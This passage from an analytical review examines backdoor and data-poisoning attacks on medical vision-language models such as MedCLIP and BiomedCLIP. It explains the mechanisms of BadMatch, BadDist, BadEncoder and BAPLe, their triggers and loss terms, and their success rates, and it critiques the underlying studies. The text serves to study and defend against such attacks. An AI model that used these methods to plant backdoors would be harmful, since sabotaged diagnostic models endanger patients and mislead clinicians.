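Under label matching, if 5% of the images have a wrong label, 5% of all possible image-text pairs contain one of those images, however many texts there are. In a batch of 100 images and 100 sentences, that would be 500 of the 10,000 pairs. Under strict pairing, attaching 5% of the reports to the wrong image would affect five of the 100 pairs treated as matches. The number of affected pairs is 100 times higher under label matching, but the share is the same.

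Each image's targets also add up to one, however many texts it is matched with. Over ten passes through the data, a mislabelled image has a total target weight of ten, whether it is matched with the same false report ten times or with 1,000 different sentences.

The share does grow if the texts have wrong labels as well. With an error rate of p among the images and q among the texts, and errors that occur independently, the share of pairs with at least one wrong label is

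$$1-(1-p)(1-q)$$

If 5% of image labels and 5% of text labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, 9.75% of pairs contain at least one wrong label. The share of pairs with the wrong target can be lower because two errors sometimes cancel. For example, if the extractor labels both a pneumonia image and a pneumonia text "edema", they still match.

*Class2Simi* (2020) proves that when class labels containing errors are used to decide which pairs match, a smaller share of pairs than of labels is wrong. The proof assumes at least eight equally common classes and error rates that depend only on the class. Most pairs do not match, and a wrong label usually does not change that. For ten classes and 5% random label errors, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 1.9% over all pairs. But 9.7% of the pairs that should match are labeled as non-matching, and 9.7% of the pairs labeled as matching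 should not be. *Class2Simi* treats false matches as the more serious error, because a model that has merged two classes is unlikely to separate them later.

Label matching can therefore nearly double the rate of false matches when both sides have errors. This is a disadvantage compared with strict pairing, which needs no labels and so has no extraction errors. But the increase is far smaller than if the rate were multiplied by the number of texts.

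Random label errors at a higher rate can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Selective-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested a method that gives photographs with the same label similar embeddings, using a standard collection with 100 classes. A simple classifier based on these embeddings was 72.7% accurate when the labels were correct and 58.3% accurate when 20% of them were random. A model that ignored the labels and learned only to match two altered copies of the same photograph reached 56.2%, so the errors removed most of the benefit of having labels.

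Errors between similar classes did less damage in the same test. Accuracy was still 68.0% when 40% of the labels were wrong in this way. All these tests used images alone, and the method treats photographs with the same label as full matches, so MedCLIP may lose a different amount of accuracy.

### What label matching makes easier for an attacker

Although the multiplication argument is weak, label matching does give an attacker more places to interfere:

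| Place | What an attacker could change | Effect on matching |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels | The findings recorded for chosen images | Those images match genuine texts about the wrong disease |
| Text collection | Sentences added to the collection or reworded | The altered texts can match images from any patient with the same label |
| Label extractor | The rules or instructions for reading reports | Every report with the affected wording can get the wrong findings |
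| Mapping between vocabularies | The standard term that replaces a label's original name | A whole class of images or texts can change its meaning |

The image labels are probably the most useful of these for planting a backdoor. An attacker can add a trigger to an image and change the label in the same record, which links the two. A corrupted extractor could affect far more records, but it reads only text, so its errors would have to involve wording that accompanies something visible in the image, such as a chest drain. Changing the mapping would also affect ordinary images, and the resulting drop in clean accuracy might reveal the attack.

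Evidence on attacks through the text collection comes from strictly paired models. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a basic attack made CLIP misclassify a chosen image in 62.5% of trials, and refining the choice and wording of the texts raised this above 87.5%. The success rate stopped improving at about 35 poisoned texts per image. Under label matching, an attacker would not have to attach such texts to a particular image, although no one appears to have tried this.

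Under label matching, an attacker can also change an image's label without forging a report. Under strict pairing, the attacker usually supplies false text with each triggered image. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) still describes this as standard practice, with captions made by inserting the target class into template sentences. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares supplying false text to changing labels in ordinary supervised learning, which label matching lets an attacker do directly.

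The advantage is limited because the text in a strict-pairing attack can also be genuine. Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the training data, and an attacker could copy another patient's report in the same way. An attacker can also leave every caption unchanged and add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Huang and colleagues tested this, and the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time with ResNet-50 but only 19.0% with the vision transformer.

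The mismatch is easier to notice under strict pairing, because the copied report sits beside the wrong image and a radiologist or a program can compare the two. Under label matching, the texts can all be genuine and correctly labelled, so someone inspecting them would find nothing wrong. The false entry is in the image's list of findings, and checking it means rereading the image or finding the original report, which the collection's publisher may never have released.

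Finally, label matching pulls a mislabelled image towards a whole class, whereas under strict pairing a single false report may pull it towards details unrelated to the disease, such as one radiologist's phrasing. Carlini and Terzis had to gather varied captions to avoid this kind of problem. MedCLIP supplies the variety automatically, because it compares a mislabelled image with new sentences at every pass, and the best-matching sentences have the false finding in common. If many mislabelled images share a trigger, each one links the trigger to the same finding. An attacker with 300 records can get a similar effect under strict pairing by choosing 300 varied reports, so label matching should help an attacker most when they control only a few records.

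### No test under equal conditions

No published study appears to have poisoned both a strictly paired model and a label-matched model under the same conditions. Jin and colleagues attacked only MedCLIP, so a high success rate in their experiments shows that label matching is vulnerable, but not that it is more vulnerable than strict pairing.

Their test of batch size can't show whether strict pairing protects against the attack, although it resembles a comparison with strict pairing. They varied the number of images and texts in a batch and found that the attack was much weaker with a batch of one than with a batch of four. They explain that a single image can match only its own text. But with only one text, the target and the predicted share are both 1 whatever the embeddings are, so the loss is always zero and the model learns nothing from the match.

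The closest thing to an equal comparison uses images without text. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of the training images for ordinary classifiers and for contrastive models that match altered copies of the same image. They adjusted training length so that both types had similar accuracy on clean images.

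| Image collection | Attack success, ordinary classifiers (%) | Attack success, contrastive models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 31.5 to 99.2 | 61.5 to 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 83.7 to 99.7 | 82.5 to 98.1 |
| ImageNet100 (100 classes) | 84.2 to 98.4 | 42.4 to 48.1 |

The ranges for the classifiers cover three kinds of trigger. Those for the contrastive models cover three training methods with one kind of trigger. Neither type of model was consistently easier to attack, and the collection and trigger made a large difference. A comparison of strict pairing with label matching could give equally mixed results.

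The medical evidence is even less direct. Li, Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the labels used to train MGLL on chest X-rays, and its AUC with a simple classifier fell from 0.839 to 0.796. CLIP scored 0.714 with complete data, but the researchers did not test it with damaged data for comparison. The experiment also tested missing labels, which reduce what a model learns, rather than false labels, which make it learn something wrong.

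MIMIC-CXR would allow a fair test because it has both reports and disease labels. Researchers could put the same trigger on the same images, give those images false reports in one training run and false labels in the other, and keep the encoders and the number of training steps the same. They would need to vary the number of poisoned images and include very small numbers, because with a few hundred, both attacks might succeed almost every time.

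## BadMatch and BadDist: planting backdoors in MedCLIP

Jin and colleagues' study of backdoors in MedCLIP, released in January 2024, is still the most direct evidence of what deliberate label errors do to a model trained by label matching. Their BadMatch attack trains MedCLIP further on data in which some images have both a trigger and a false label. Their BadDist attack alters the model beforehand so that it reacts more strongly to the trigger. Together, the two attacks made MedCLIP assign up to 100% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

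The attacks used far more poisoned data than the abstract suggests, and one kind of trigger barely worked on one of the two test sets. The study also lacks the controls needed to show that label matching was responsible.

### How BadMatch works

BadMatch leaves MedCLIP's training method unchanged. When the program assembles a batch, it picks some images at random, adds the trigger to each and replaces its list of findings with the attacker's list. The texts keep their correct labels. The false lists raise the soft targets between triggered images and texts about the wrong condition, and after enough examples the model learns to associate the trigger with that condition.

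Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained MedCLIP model on part of MIMIC-CXR, so their results concern false labels in the fine-tuning data, not in the original pretraining data.

They also never name the target class. It was probably the class without disease, because their worked example turns a positive image negative and they cite a high rate of missed disease as a sign of success. That would also explain how an attack trained on MIMIC-CXR could carry over to a COVID-19 test, since MedCLIP's 14 findings include "no finding" but not COVID-19.

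### How BadDist works

Jin and colleagues noticed that the original MedCLIP gives an X-ray nearly the same embedding with and without a trigger, especially when the trigger blends into the picture. An attacker wants the model to treat the two versions differently, so BadDist moves their embeddings further apart by comparing an altered copy of the model with the original.

Let c and c′ be the embeddings of an ordinary image in the original and the altered model, and b and b′ the embeddings of the same image with the trigger. Averaged over the training images, the two loss terms are

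$$L_{clean} = -\cos(c, c'), \qquad L_{poi} = \cos(b, b')$$

Training makes their weighted sum as small as possible:

$$L_{BadDist} = 5\,L_{clean} + L_{poi}$$

The clean term rewards the altered model for leaving the embeddings of ordinary images where they were, while the poison term rewards it for moving those of triggered images away from their old positions. The two models start out identical, so both cosines are 1 and the total is −4. If ordinary images stay put and triggered ones end up at right angles to their old embeddings, the total falls to −5. It reaches its minimum of −6 when triggered images point in exactly the opposite direction.

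The weight of five on the clean-image term protects clean accuracy. Fully reversing the embeddings of triggered images, from a cosine of 1 to −1, lowers the total loss by 2, but letting the cosine for clean images fall from 1 to 0.6 raises it by the same amount.

The poison term doesn't specify where triggered images should end up, so BadDist alone can make the model fail on them but can't make it predict a particular class. For a targeted attack, Jin and colleagues run BadDist first and then use BadMatch to match the displaced images with the texts of the target class.

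### Who could carry out each attack

An attacker using BadDist needs access to the whole model and control over its training, but doesn't need labels or reports for the images. Anyone who republishes an altered copy of MedCLIP would meet these conditions.

BadMatch is also open, at least in principle, to someone who only contributes labelled images to a collection.

Jin and colleagues focus on attackers who republish a model. They consider pretraining hard to poison because large companies draw on many sources and follow strict procedures, and they think hospitals have little reason to sabotage a model they intend to use. Their argument about pretraining fits OpenAI or Google better than MedCLIP, which a small team trained in eight hours on two hospital collections. Their argument about hospitals does not account for contractors and outside suppliers of local data.

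How to read the results also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who republishes a model can poison as much of the training data as they like, so needing only a small poisoned share helps them little. It matters to an outside contributor, but that person can't control how long the developer trains. Jin and colleagues controlled both, raising the poisoned share until the backdoor worked well enough and then shortening the training to find how little was needed.

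### Triggers, test sets and measurements

The study uses two kinds of trigger. A patch trigger is a small square, white on the COVIDX images and black on the RSNA images, placed where it blends into the X-ray. A frequency trigger mixes faint, broad patterns from an unrelated photograph into the whole image and leaves it looking almost unchanged.

COVIDX and RSNA are the two-class datasets that Wang and colleagues had used to test MedCLIP on COVID-19 and pneumonia. Jin and colleagues attacked both the ResNet-50 version of MedCLIP and the Swin version, which they labelled "ViT". They ran every experiment five times.

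The paper uses "BA", short for backdoor accuracy, to mean clean accuracy. It reports the attack success rate, which measures whether the backdoor works, as "BSR".

The tables also include BadEncoder, an earlier attack by Jia, Liu and Gong (2021). The top row of each table gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported for MedCLIP without any attack. All figures are percentages.

**COVIDX**

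| Trigger | Attack | ResNet: clean accuracy | ResNet: attack success | Swin: clean accuracy | Swin: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (Wang and colleagues) | 84.7 | – | 80.1 | – |
| Patch | BadEncoder | 75.6 | 36.2 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| Patch | BadEncoder, then BadMatch | 79.7 | 99.5 | 80.0 | 92.4 |
| Patch | BadMatch | 75.2 | 98.2 | 78.6 | 98.0 |
| Patch | BadDist, then BadMatch | 79.7 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 99.4 |
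| Frequency | BadEncoder | 73.2 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 100.0 |
| Frequency | BadEncoder, then BadMatch | 73.3 | 95.5 | 68.7 | 100.0 |
| Frequency | BadMatch | 73.7 | 91.0 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Frequency | BadDist, then BadMatch | 73.5 | 99.3 | 77.4 | 100.0 |

**RSNA**

| Trigger | Attack | ResNet: clean accuracy | ResNet: attack success | Swin: clean accuracy | Swin: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
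| None | None (Wang and colleagues) | 74.2 | – | 74.5 | – |
| Patch | BadEncoder | 69.4 | 57.3 | 76.6 | 43.2 |
| Patch | BadEncoder, then BadMatch | 76.2 | 52.0 | 75.6 | 52.6 |
| Patch | BadMatch | 74.1 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 34.4 |
| Patch | BadDist, then BadMatch | 70.6 | 63.2 | 75.5 | 47.3 |
| Frequency | BadEncoder | 65.9 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 99.7 |
| Frequency | BadEncoder, then BadMatch | 64.1 | 97.1 | 70.7 | 99.9 |
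| Frequency | BadMatch | 66.5 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 99.9 |
| Frequency | BadDist, then BadMatch | 72.4 | 99.2 | 72.4 | 100.0 |

### Where the attacks worked

On COVIDX, BadMatch used only false labels and made MedCLIP assign 98% of patched images to the target class with either encoder. Adding BadDist raised this by just over one percentage point, because there was almost no room for improvement.

The patch attacks did much worse on RSNA. BadMatch had a success rate of 51% with ResNet and 34% with Swin, and BadDist raised these to 63% and 47%. Jin and colleagues attribute the low rates to how well the patches blend into the image. That may be part of the reason, but they also used fewer poisoned images and trained for less time than in the COVIDX runs.

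Frequency triggers worked in every case, and BadMatch succeeded 91 to 92% of the time with ResNet and nearly 100% with Swin. But it also lowered clean accuracy, most of all with Swin on COVIDX, where the model classified only 63.8% of ordinary images correctly. That is 16 points below Wang and colleagues' figure for the original model, and a hospital that tested the model on its own patients might well notice the drop.

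BadDist was most useful for repairing some of that damage. It raised the 63.8% to 77.4%, and on RSNA it raised clean accuracy with frequency triggers by about six points for each encoder. BadDist first separates triggered images from ordinary ones, which plausibly helps because the original model places the two so close together that BadMatch alone moves both.

Jin and colleagues write in their abstract that the combined attack maintains MedCLIP's performance on clean data. This is roughly right for Swin, where clean accuracy stays within three points of the original on both test sets. But for ResNet on COVIDX, it is 5 points lower with the patch trigger and 11 points lower with the frequency trigger. Some of the difference could come from the wording of the class descriptions, which Jin and colleagues chose themselves. They do not report an unattacked model's accuracy on COVIDX or RSNA under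 their own conditions, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the attack.

Jin and colleagues rank the methods by the average of clean accuracy and attack success. BadDist followed by BadMatch ranks first in six of eight groups, though some of its leads are tiny. With the patch and ResNet on COVIDX, for example, it scores 89.58, compared with 89.56 for BadEncoder followed by BadMatch.

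The paper's tables also contain mistakes. The printed average for BadMatch with the frequency trigger and ResNet on RSNA is 0.6903, but the two figures it summarizes average 0.7903. Elsewhere, a mean success rate of 0.9946 has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is impossible for five values that can't exceed 1. The RSNA test set is described as having 400 images, so an accuracy averaged over five runs can only end in 0 or 5 at the fourth decimal place. Most of the RSNA accuracies end in other digits, so either the test set or the averaging must have differed from the description. These errors don't undermine a gap as wide as 98% against 36%, but they are a reason to ignore differences of a point or two.

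### The comparison with BadEncoder

BadEncoder needs no labels or text. The attacker picks an ordinary image of the target class as a reference and trains the image encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same embedding as the reference. A classifier that recognises the reference will then put the triggered images in the same class.

Jia and colleagues use a loss that pulls triggered images towards the reference, keeps the reference where the original model had placed it, and keeps ordinary images in place. BadDist has a counterpart only to the last of these aims.

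All three parts of the attack were necessary in a test with photographs of ten kinds of object. The full attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Without the pull towards the reference, the success rate was 9.5%, about the same as guessing. When the reference could drift, the rate was 59.2%. When ordinary images could drift, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack also failed because the damaged model no longer recognised the reference.

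The choice of reference image can decide whether the attack succeeds. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier did not recognise them as trucks. Using all three together gave 99.2%.

BadEncoder did poorly on MedCLIP with patch triggers but succeeded at least 99.7% of the time with frequency triggers. Jin and colleagues do not identify the reference image they used. If it was the same for both kinds of trigger, MedCLIP must have recognised it, and the patches rather than the reference image caused the poor results. Jia and colleagues, who developed BadEncoder, had found that it fails when the patch is too small, and the patches on the X-rays covered a smaller share of the image than the one Jia's team used against CLIP.

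Jin and colleagues also tuned the weights of BadDist's two terms for the best balance of attack success and clean accuracy, but ran BadEncoder with its default weights. BadEncoder might have done better if its weights had been tuned too.

With frequency triggers, BadEncoder's success rate left little room for improvement. It matched or slightly beat BadDist followed by BadMatch in three of the four cases and trailed by 0.3 points in the other. The combined attack's advantage was in clean accuracy, which was about six points higher in two of the cases.

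BadEncoder's success has an awkward implication for Jin and colleagues' argument about weak pairing. An attack that never touches a label can put a nearly perfect backdoor into MedCLIP, so for an attacker who republishes models, label matching isn't the weakness that matters. The same attack works on a strictly paired model. Jia and colleagues altered the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP and tested it with zero-shot classification:

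| Test images | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Triggered images in the target class before (%) | Triggered images in the target class after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 29.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 | 99.8 |
| Ten kinds of object | 94.6 | 92.8 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| House numbers | 11.7 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

The attack did not require access to CLIP's training data. In another experiment, with a smaller encoder, the attack used food photographs unrelated to the encoder's training data or the test images, and still succeeded 85 to 98% of the time.

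### Making the model fail without choosing a class

Jin and colleagues also used BadDist alone, as an untargeted attack that only has to make MedCLIP misclassify triggered images. They tested the Swin version on MIMIC-5x200, where the original model classified about 55% of the images correctly. After the attack, accuracy was still about 54% on ordinary images but fell to 21% on images with a patch and 13% on images with a frequency trigger.

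They describe this as a ten-class test and call 13% close to random guessing. But MIMIC-5x200 has five classes, according to Wang and colleagues, who created it. Random guessing would then give 20%, so the patch result equals chance and the frequency result is clearly below it.

A result below chance makes sense given the loss. The poison term is lowest when a triggered image's embedding points in the opposite direction to its original embedding. Reversing an embedding changes the sign of its similarity to every text, so the closest class becomes the farthest. If the original model classified an image correctly, reversing the image's embedding moves the correct class to last place.

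It is unclear how much of the drop comes from BadDist. The frequency trigger changes the whole image and might also confuse an unaltered MedCLIP, and Jin and colleagues don't report the unaltered model's accuracy on triggered images.

### The poisoned share

Jin and colleagues' best-known claim is that 0.05% misaligned data can produce a 99% attack success rate. But in the results they state that all the frequency attacks poisoned 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, and in the conclusion they refer to "a modest 5% misalignment".

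The appendix lists the settings tested, with poisoned proportions between 0.05 and 0.2. The published algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each image and poisons the image if the number is below the proportion, so a proportion of 0.05 means 5% of the images. The abstract's "0.05 percent" looks like the proportion 0.05 with the word "percent" added by mistake.

The table shows the final settings that the appendix highlights. The last column is the share multiplied by the number of training steps and the batch size of 32, assuming one batch per step.

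| Trigger and test set | Encoder | Share poisoned (%) | Training steps | Triggered images shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, COVIDX | ResNet | 20 | 4,000 | 25,600 |
| Patch, COVIDX | Swin | 20 | 2,000 | 12,800 |
| Patch, RSNA | ResNet | 10 | 1,500 | 4,800 |
| Patch, RSNA | Swin | 5 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Frequency, COVIDX | ResNet | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Frequency, COVIDX | Swin | 5 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
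| Frequency, RSNA | Swin | 5 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

For the frequency trigger with ResNet on RSNA, the appendix highlights no final setting, but every run listed used 5%.

The 99% success rates with a patch on COVIDX therefore came from poisoning a fifth of the data, 400 times the 0.05% stated in the abstract. If the abstract's figure were correct, the frequency attack with ResNet on COVIDX would have shown the model only about eight triggered images. Eight examples seem unlikely to have produced a 91% success rate.

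The weak patch results on RSNA may also be due to the small number of triggered images used in training. With Swin, the RSNA run used 1,600, against 12,800 in the COVIDX run. Jin and colleagues did not try poisoned shares above 10% for patches on RSNA, although they had needed 20% on COVIDX. Frequency triggers needed a much smaller share, so the kind of trigger matters too. But the two patch experiments differ in the patch, the test set, the poisoned share and the length of training, so the weak results cannot be attributed to any one of these.

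No run used less than 5%, so the study doesn't establish the smallest share that would work. It could be far lower. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 false pairs to attack a strictly paired model, although they trained it from scratch.

It is also unclear how many different images were poisoned, because Jin and colleagues do not state the size of the MIMIC-CXR subset. They write that they sampled a small amount of data to poison, which suggests a fixed group of images. But the published algorithm makes a new selection in every batch, so an image might be clean in one pass through the data and triggered in the next. At 20% per pass, about 89% of the images would have had the trigger at least once after ten passes. Only someone who runs the training could poison data this way, because a contributor of false records has to choose a fixed set in advance.

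Jin and colleagues presented the study at an IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning in April 2024, and the abstract in the conference record still gives 0.05 percent. Checking the code linked in the paper would settle which value they used. Until someone confirms a lower number, 5 to 20 percent is the better reading.

### What an unattacked model would have scored

Jia and colleagues also measured how often an unaltered model put triggered images in the target class. This baseline is necessary because a model may favour that class even without a backdoor. In their house-number test, the unaltered CLIP was bad at the task and favoured the target digit, so it put 54% of the triggered images in that class, compared with about 10% if it had chosen evenly among the ten digits. Jin and colleagues adopted the attack and the name for clean accuracy but left out this baseline.

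It matters most for patches on RSNA. Jin and colleagues do not explain whether they excluded images that already belonged to the target class. Suppose they counted all the images, half of which belong to each class, and an unattacked model classifies a share a of each class correctly. If it ignores the patch, its apparent success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever its accuracy. The eight success rates for patches on RSNA average 50.1%. On this reading, the patches may have had no effect at all.

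If the evaluation did exclude the target class, the baseline would be the model's error rate on the other class, or about 25%. Then BadMatch's 51% with ResNet would indicate a real but weak backdoor, and its 34% with Swin would be barely above the baseline.

The COVIDX patch results are easier to attribute to the backdoor. The 98% success rate is far above either baseline, and BadEncoder reached only 36% with the same patch and the ResNet encoder, so the patch alone probably doesn't make an X-ray look like the target class.

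All 16 results with frequency triggers, across four attacks, two encoders and two test sets, are above 90%, so they are not reassuring in the same way. These triggers may be easy to learn, or the original MedCLIP might already assign many of the triggered images to one class, because the triggers alter the whole image. Jin and colleagues say that the original model barely distinguishes triggered from clean images, which is evidence against the second explanation, but they give no figures. Running the unattacked model once on the triggered test images would have answered the question.

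### No strictly paired model for comparison

Jin and colleagues took the high success rates as proof that unpaired training amplifies a small number of wrong labels, but they did not attack a strictly paired model. They had the data to train one, since they fine-tuned MedCLIP on image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR.

Their batch-size test, which used BadDist and then BadMatch with the patch on COVIDX, can't take its place, because MedCLIP's loss is always zero in a batch of one. At that batch size, they were in effect measuring the model as BadDist had left it, and the low success rate confirms that BadDist alone can't direct images to a chosen class.

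The attack on the ResNet model still worked almost every time with batches of four. Jin and colleagues state that they kept everything else the same, which would include the number of training steps. If so, the model saw about 3,200 triggered images instead of 25,600, and the main experiments probably used many more poisoned examples than the attack required.

The same study briefly tested several defences, but only against the patch attack on the ResNet model, and none stopped it reliably.

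### Later work

No independent team appears to have repeated BadMatch or BadDist. Later research on backdoors in medical models has used other methods, so it supports the general concern but does not confirm these results.

Jin and colleagues observed that medical images naturally contain marks that resemble triggers. *BadToken* (2025) uses one such mark, the letter "L" that radiographers routinely place on X-rays to show the left side of the body, to attack a generative model that writes diagnoses from chest X-rays. The attack worked on 98% of 50 test images, and the model also gave malicious advice for one image without the added trigger.

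An ordinary mark, such as a letter on an X-ray, can therefore serve as a deliberate trigger. But many unaltered X-rays have such a letter, so the backdoor could affect patients nobody had targeted, and a run of strange diagnoses might expose it.

*BAPLe* (2024) appeared seven months after Jin and colleagues' study and claims to be the first to show that medical foundation models are vulnerable to backdoors "even when data is scarce". Its attack happens during prompt learning, when a hospital adapts a model with a few local examples. The follow-up, *BAPLe++* (2026), contrasts this with earlier attacks that retrain large models on substantial amounts of poisoned data. BadMatch fits the description of those earlier attacks if its poisoned share was 5 to 20%, but hardly does if the share was 0.05%.

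## BAPLe and BAPLe++: backdoors added when a hospital adapts a model

Jin and colleagues planted their backdoors by retraining MedCLIP with its own loss, which changes the values inside the model. BAPLe, an attack from August 2024, leaves the model unchanged and hides the backdoor in the small add-on that adapts the model to a hospital's task. It worked on all four medical models tested, three of which had learned from captions rather than disease labels. A follow-up from November 2026, BAPLe++, showed that such a backdoor can survive a move to another model. It also proposed a repair, which removed most of the backdoor in some cases and little of it in others.

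### Learning a prompt from a few images

Zero-shot classification depends on how the user words the class descriptions, and small changes matter. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, give an example in which adding the word "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on a set of object photographs by more than five percentage points. They proposed letting training choose the wording. Their method, CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with M trainable vectors:

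$$t_i = [V]_1\,[V]_2 \cdots [V]_M\,[\text{class } i]$$

Each vector has the same length as the vectors the text encoder uses for ordinary words (512 numbers in CLIP), but it doesn't have to match any real word. The text encoder turns t_i into an embedding. The probability of class i is then the fraction from the standard contrastive loss, with one text per class in place of the batch.

Training adjusts the vectors to raise the probability of the correct class for each labelled image, while both encoders stay frozen. With 16 vectors shared by all classes, training changes only 8,192 numbers. Given 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat handwritten descriptions by about 15 percentage points on average across 11 non-medical image datasets.

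Prompt tuning suits hospitals because few images have labels and because clinical data is sensitive, which favours leaving the model frozen (Tran and Shen, 2026, *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models*).

CoOp's gains on medical images are real but unreliable. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested CoOp with BiomedCLIP on 11 medical datasets. BiomedCLIP averaged 54.4% with written descriptions. CoOp lowered this to 50.1% with one labelled image per class and raised it to 66.7% with 16. Results also depended heavily on which images were used for training. On a COVID-19 task, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 74.4% across 20 random selections. A hospital that receives a mediocre prompt therefore has little reason to suspect an attack, since an unlucky choice of training images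 could explain the poor results.

People also can't check a learned prompt by reading it. The prompt consists of vectors, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to see which "words" they represent.

### How BAPLe hides a backdoor in a prompt

*BAPLe* considers a hospital that sends a few labelled images to an outside company and asks for a prompt suited to its task. A dishonest company could send back a prompt with a backdoor. *BAPLe++* adds a second route, in which the attacker posts the prompt on a public site such as Hugging Face and hospitals download it. *TrojanWave* (Hanif, Agro and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about "Prompt-as-a-Service" for audio models.

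To make the prompt, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and labels them with the chosen class. The attacker then trains the prompt and the trigger together, using a loss with one term for classifying ordinary images correctly and another for assigning triggered images to the chosen class. The trigger combines a small logo or piece of text, like those often found on medical images, with a faint pattern that people are unlikely to notice.

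The attacker trains the trigger as well as the prompt because the image encoder is frozen, so the same picture always gets the same embedding. Suppose an X-ray of pneumonia has a similarity of 0.30 with the pneumonia text and 0.25 with the normal text. To change the answer to "normal", the trigger has to close a gap of 0.05. If an ordinary patch barely changes the image's embedding, it might close only 0.01 of that gap. Changing the prompt can help by moving the two text embeddings, but they still have to classify ordinary images correctly. Training the trigger lets the attacker look for a pattern that changes the image's embedding substantially.

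The approach also works outside medicine. *BadCLIP* (Bai et al., 2024) attacked the general-purpose CLIP model during prompt learning, with success rates above 99% in most cases on 11 datasets.

After an attacker supplies the prompt, someone must still put the trigger on the images that the hospital wants to classify. This requires access to the images before the model processes them, which a company that only sells prompts may not have. In the published reviews of *BAPLe*, peer reviewers disagreed about how much this threat matters. One senior reviewer recommended rejecting the paper because such attacks are "not a common concern in medical imaging", while two others recommended acceptance. The paper appeared at a medical imaging conference in October 2024. Neither BAPLe paper describes an attack on a real hospital.

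### Twelve combinations of model and dataset

BAPLe tested four models on six datasets. It tested MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on three sets of chest X-rays. It tested PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for microscope images of tissue, on three sets of such images: Kather (bowel cancer), PanNuke (many cancers) and DigestPath (tumours of the digestive system). Training used 32 images per class and a stated poisoning rate of 5%. Each class was used in turn as the attacker's target, and the results are averages over all targets.

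Both papers use "BA" for backdoor accuracy, meaning the attack success rate. The MedCLIP study by Jin and colleagues uses it for clean accuracy, so a BA of 99% there means the model is highly accurate on clean inputs, not that the attack succeeded.

The table comes from BAPLe++, which reran BAPLe and took the other figures from the 2024 paper. BadNets is an older attack that adds a fixed patch. Here the attacker used it during prompt learning, with the model frozen. All figures are percentages.

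| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe prompt | Attack success, BadNets | Attack success, BAPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID-19 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 51.0 | 99.6 |
| MedCLIP | RSNA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 37.3 | 99.5 |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 58.5 | 47.2 | 28.4 | 99.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | COVID-19 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | RSNA | 58.2 | 63.6 | 94.2 | 99.9 |
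| BiomedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 35.1 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| PLIP | Kather | 90.8 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 98.2 |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 81.1 | 83.4 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 92.0 | 90.2 | 62.3 | 96.8 |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 89.9 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 95.5 |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 90.5 |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 90.6 | 90.3 | 51.8 | 82.0 |

BAPLe succeeded more than 90% of the time in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was QuiltNet on DigestPath, where the 2024 paper had reported a success rate above 90%. The two teams share several members, so the second run is not an independent confirmation.

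Accuracy on clean data usually did not reveal the backdoor. In 11 cases it was at most three points lower than with a clean prompt, well within the variation that Kang and colleagues saw between selections of training images. But MedCLIP lost 11 points on MIMIC-CXR, so the 2024 paper's statement that the attack does not compromise accuracy on clean data is too strong for that case.

The attack used strikingly little poisoned data. On the nine-class Kather images, 8 poisoned images among 288 were enough for a success rate above 90%. The paper describes this as a 5% poisoning rate, but 8 of 288 is 2.8%, and 5% would be about 14 images. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because in a separate test with PLIP on the same images, the success rate was 95% with 3% of the images poisoned and 59% with 1%.

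BAPLe trains the trigger along with the prompt, so the attacker has to run the training. These numbers therefore don't show that an outsider could get the same result by slipping eight altered images into a hospital's files. Like someone who republishes a model, an attacker who runs the training gains little from needing so few poisoned images.

In tests with PLIP on Kather, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% with 32 images per class to 61.3% with eight and 0.8% with two. The faint pattern accounted for much of the effect, since it reached a 93.7% success rate without the logo.

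BAPLe changed about 0.1% as many values as the model contains and used roughly a third less graphics-card capacity than retraining the whole model. Retraining the whole model with only 32 images per class was also less effective. On MedCLIP, the fixed patch succeeded 52 to 77% of the time after this retraining, far less often than BAPLe.

### MedCLIP and the models trained on captions

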